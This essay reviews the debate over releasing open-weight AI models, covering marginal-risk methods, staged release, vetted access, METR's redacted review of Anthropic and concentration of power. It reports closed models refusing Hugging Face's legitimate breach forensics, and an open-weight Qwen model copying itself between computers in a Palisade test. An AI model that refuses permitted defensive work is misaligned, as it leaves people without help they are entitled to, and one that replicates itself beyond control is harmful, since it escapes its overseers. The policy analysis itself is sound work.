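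The signatories argue that a start-up or university can build on an open-weight model without training its own or paying frontier-model prices for every task. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications then compete for its business. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and do not depend on one provider.

The letter also argues that openness can improve safety, because closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while many researchers can search an open model for weaknesses and build safeguards for it. The signatories admit that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they consider a ban the wrong response.

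Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make a more qualified case for open weights. Developers of closed models regularly retire old ones, so other scientists can't repeat experiments that used them. Safety filters also block some legitimate research, such as simulating how people behave online when the behaviour includes abuse. But tracing a model's biases to their source also requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish. Open models also do little to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

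AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents essential tools from a few firms. Many people want to adapt models themselves. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. The essay would allow restrictions only with confident evidence of serious harm, and it judged that even the best models gave criminals a negligible advantage. Results from Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 have since made that judgement out of date for hacking.

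### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology.

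Amodei also opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is an authoritarian government with the world's most powerful AI. Such a government might train its model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, so a ban on open weights would not affect that government.

He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment. He acknowledged that they would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons.

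A common test would still have to examine open and closed models differently. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, explains that testers can assess a closed model with its filters and monitoring in place, because customers will use it that way. They have to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after retraining. The same rule could therefore allow a company to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights.

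### Whose interests secrecy serves

Critics accuse Anthropic of using safety arguments to protect its business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). Amodei answered that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He accepted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal".

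This answers the charge about bans, but his other proposals could also help Anthropic. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and large companies can afford mandatory tests more easily than small ones. Amodei welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities, which would reduce large companies' advantage. Sacks still objected to "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He expected long queues for approval and a handicap against China, according to Fortune (2026).

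The signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. Google and OpenAI still depend on closed models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* mentions claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after signing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that companies may also give weights away to increase demand for their other products. Almost everyone in the dispute stands to gain from the policy they favour, so we can't tell much from their motives about whether a particular model is safe to release.

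### How to measure marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging an open model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools or closed models. In early 2024, they applied their six-step method to two examples.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups |
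| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already do this |
| 3. Assess existing defences | Defenders scan their own software and pay people who report flaws | Platforms remove some images, but the programs run on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | None known | Users can train a model on one person, after which non-experts can use it |
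| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Fairly easily, because defenders can use the same models | With difficulty, because the models are already widespread |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. When they applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger, though this did not make the studies wrong.

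The answer for software flaws has since changed. In 2024 nobody knew of an attacker using an open model to find flaws, but by October 2026 GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox. A developer therefore has to repeat the analysis for each release.

The result also depends on which models GLM-5.3 is compared with. It might seem to add little compared with Mythos Preview, which it nearly matched on one hacking test. It added much more compared with the models most criminals could get, which did not include Mythos Preview.

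A more basic objection is that small additions can build up. If the test allows each new model to be 5% more dangerous than the last, 20 releases that all pass can multiply the danger by 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk first, so that companies and regulators measure each addition against a fixed limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning, and OpenAI's researchers raised the same problem when they tested gpt-oss.

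A fixed limit on total risk works only if all the leading developers observe it. Once one company has published a model above the limit, a second company that withholds a similar model gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. Marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to the risk from models already available, is therefore a sensible guide for a single developer.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out the possibility of AI escaping human control.

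### Who has to wait

The risk a release adds also differs between groups. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that each group finds a substitute for a withheld model at a constant yearly rate λ. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that a release would add for that group. The first two rates below are Commey's baseline values, and the third represents opportunistic attackers with no other source.

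| Group | Yearly rate | Has a substitute after one year | Gains from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Given these figures, withholding the model hinders defenders more than it hinders the best-equipped attackers, who can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries. It is most effective against people with few resources, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm they could do. They might commit many small frauds with a hacking model, but a few of them could do far more damage with a model that made it easy to produce a pandemic virus.

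Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, and finds that each is best under some of the rates he assumes. His model is more useful for showing what a developer would have to measure than for deciding whether to publish.

One of the four policies gives selected defenders early access before the weights become public. It gives them an exclusive head start only if they finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before publication. If defenders need six months on average (a rate μ of 2 a year) and publication follows after τ years, the chance is:

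P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

At Commey's rate for sophisticated attackers, the chance is 52% over a six-month window and about 7% over a two-week window, like the one before Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

### Tying openness to the frontier

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, which was less capable than its best closed model, and AI Frontiers saw an unspoken consensus forming that open models should stay behind the frontier. Moonshot later gave a similar reason for filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues build on this idea by matching safety checks to how capable a model is relative to the best closed models. They recommend only light checks for models well below that level, standard tests for models near it, and the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring for models above it. They also say a developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red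 line for a danger such as biological attack.

Özcan and colleagues prefer to make a model's openness depend on how safe it has been shown to be. Most models could stay open. For riskier ones, developers could let only researchers with checked credentials download the weights, as medical databases do with patient records. Other people could experiment with the models in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any degree of openness.

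| Proposal | What decides how open a model may be | What happens to the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Position relative to closed models, plus fixed red lines | Intensive tests and an audit, with no release past a red line |
| Özcan and colleagues | Evidence that release is safe | Checked users only, or no release |
| Amodei | Mandatory tests for open and closed models | Depends on the results |
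| AI Frontiers | Open unless confident evidence shows unacceptable risk | Outside evaluation, if necessary, and a documented decision |

A rule that compares open models only with the frontier allows open models to become more dangerous whenever closed models improve. It is also hard to apply when the frontier is secret, because Z.ai can't compare its model with one that OpenAI uses only internally. Red lines avoid both problems if somebody enforces them. Tse and colleagues propose rules for developers to follow, and one of the two organisations behind the proposal is a developer.

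Their framework also leaves loss of control off its list of risks that open release increases, because they found no substantial evidence of an effect. That seems too optimistic, given that an open-weight Qwen model copied itself between computers in Palisade's test and that nobody can withdraw such a model once its weights are released.

If developers let vetted researchers download the weights, the weights could leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. Giving researchers access through a sandbox is safer because the weights stay with the developer, but the developer then controls which experiments are possible.

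### When closed models refused to help

Safeguards on closed models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 breach. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

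The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Safeguards caused this refusal, so a closed developer could avoid it by giving vetted security teams a less restricted version of its model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. This helps only teams that apply before an attack begins, and they would still have to send sensitive data to another company. The Indian Express reports that security researchers had already complained about the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

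GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse, and it is useful to criminals for the same reason. The incident shows that defenders need capable models with few restrictions, but it does not show that everyone should have them.

### The evidence METR could not publish

A second cost became visible in November 2026, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw data on training and computing power, saw results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

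Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on missing evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

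Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Another group might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. According to Infobae, METR admitted that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

The review still revealed something that Anthropic had not published. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". This would have been hard to discover from the public version alone.

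In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic warned that the information could give other developers a roadmap, and also called it commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be true, but outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for business.

### Inspection without publication

Outsiders can check a secret model only if the developer gives them access to the unredacted evidence. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy and discussed the redactions in its findings.

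A reviewer cannot test what a thief could do with a model's weights from documents alone. Tse and colleagues say that testing how far an attacker could modify an open model requires full access to its weights and internal activity, and the same applies to a closed model that someone might steal. A reviewer could do this work on the developer's own computers without the weights leaving them.

The developer also should not make the final decision about what the public learns. Özcan and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes work with security agencies to turn secret findings into guidance that reveals no dangerous details. Such an institute could check whether each redaction was necessary. This would work less well if the government also wanted to hide the finding, as it might with a weakness in cryptography.

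Reviewers also need to be free to report bad news. KSL reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that the companies provide access and free use of their models. A company that disliked a review could refuse the next one. A legal right of access would remove this pressure. McCandlish says Anthropic separately plans to host outside evaluators inside the company, and sees METR's work as evidence that this is a good idea.

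More reviewers would make errors easier to catch, but each could leak what they learned, so a developer will want to admit only a few. Those few can't replace the many researchers who would study an open model in ways its developer had not considered.

### Unmatched capability in a few hands

Many supporters of openness worry more about concentrated power than about accidents. If one company or government has a far more capable model than anyone else, it might be able to dominate an economy or silence its opponents, and secrecy would help preserve that advantage. Amodei fears that authoritarian governments could use AI this way. Brookings warns that a small group of AI companies with closed models could shape regulation to keep out competitors.

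Concentrated power can be a problem even if nobody abuses it. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who uses it. If many services depend on the same model, one flaw can also affect them all, much as the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in widely used processors affected many computers in 2018.

Open release reduces these dangers by giving other people similar abilities, but it gives them to attackers too. As Commey puts it, release narrows the gap between strong and weak actors and raises the total capability in circulation. That may be worthwhile when the danger is a dominant company, because rivals can compete with it and customers can leave. The added risk outweighs the benefit when one malicious person can cause a catastrophe that millions of well-meaning users can't undo.

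Open weights may also do less to limit the concentration of power than their supporters hope. Running the largest models takes a lot of computing power, so companies and states benefit more from open weights than ordinary people do. Published models are usually months behind closed ones, and a laboratory that uses its best model to speed up its own research might extend its lead whatever others publish. Publishing that model would remove the lead, but it would also be the most dangerous release.

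The alternative is to limit what the developer itself can do with such a model. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to doing so alone.
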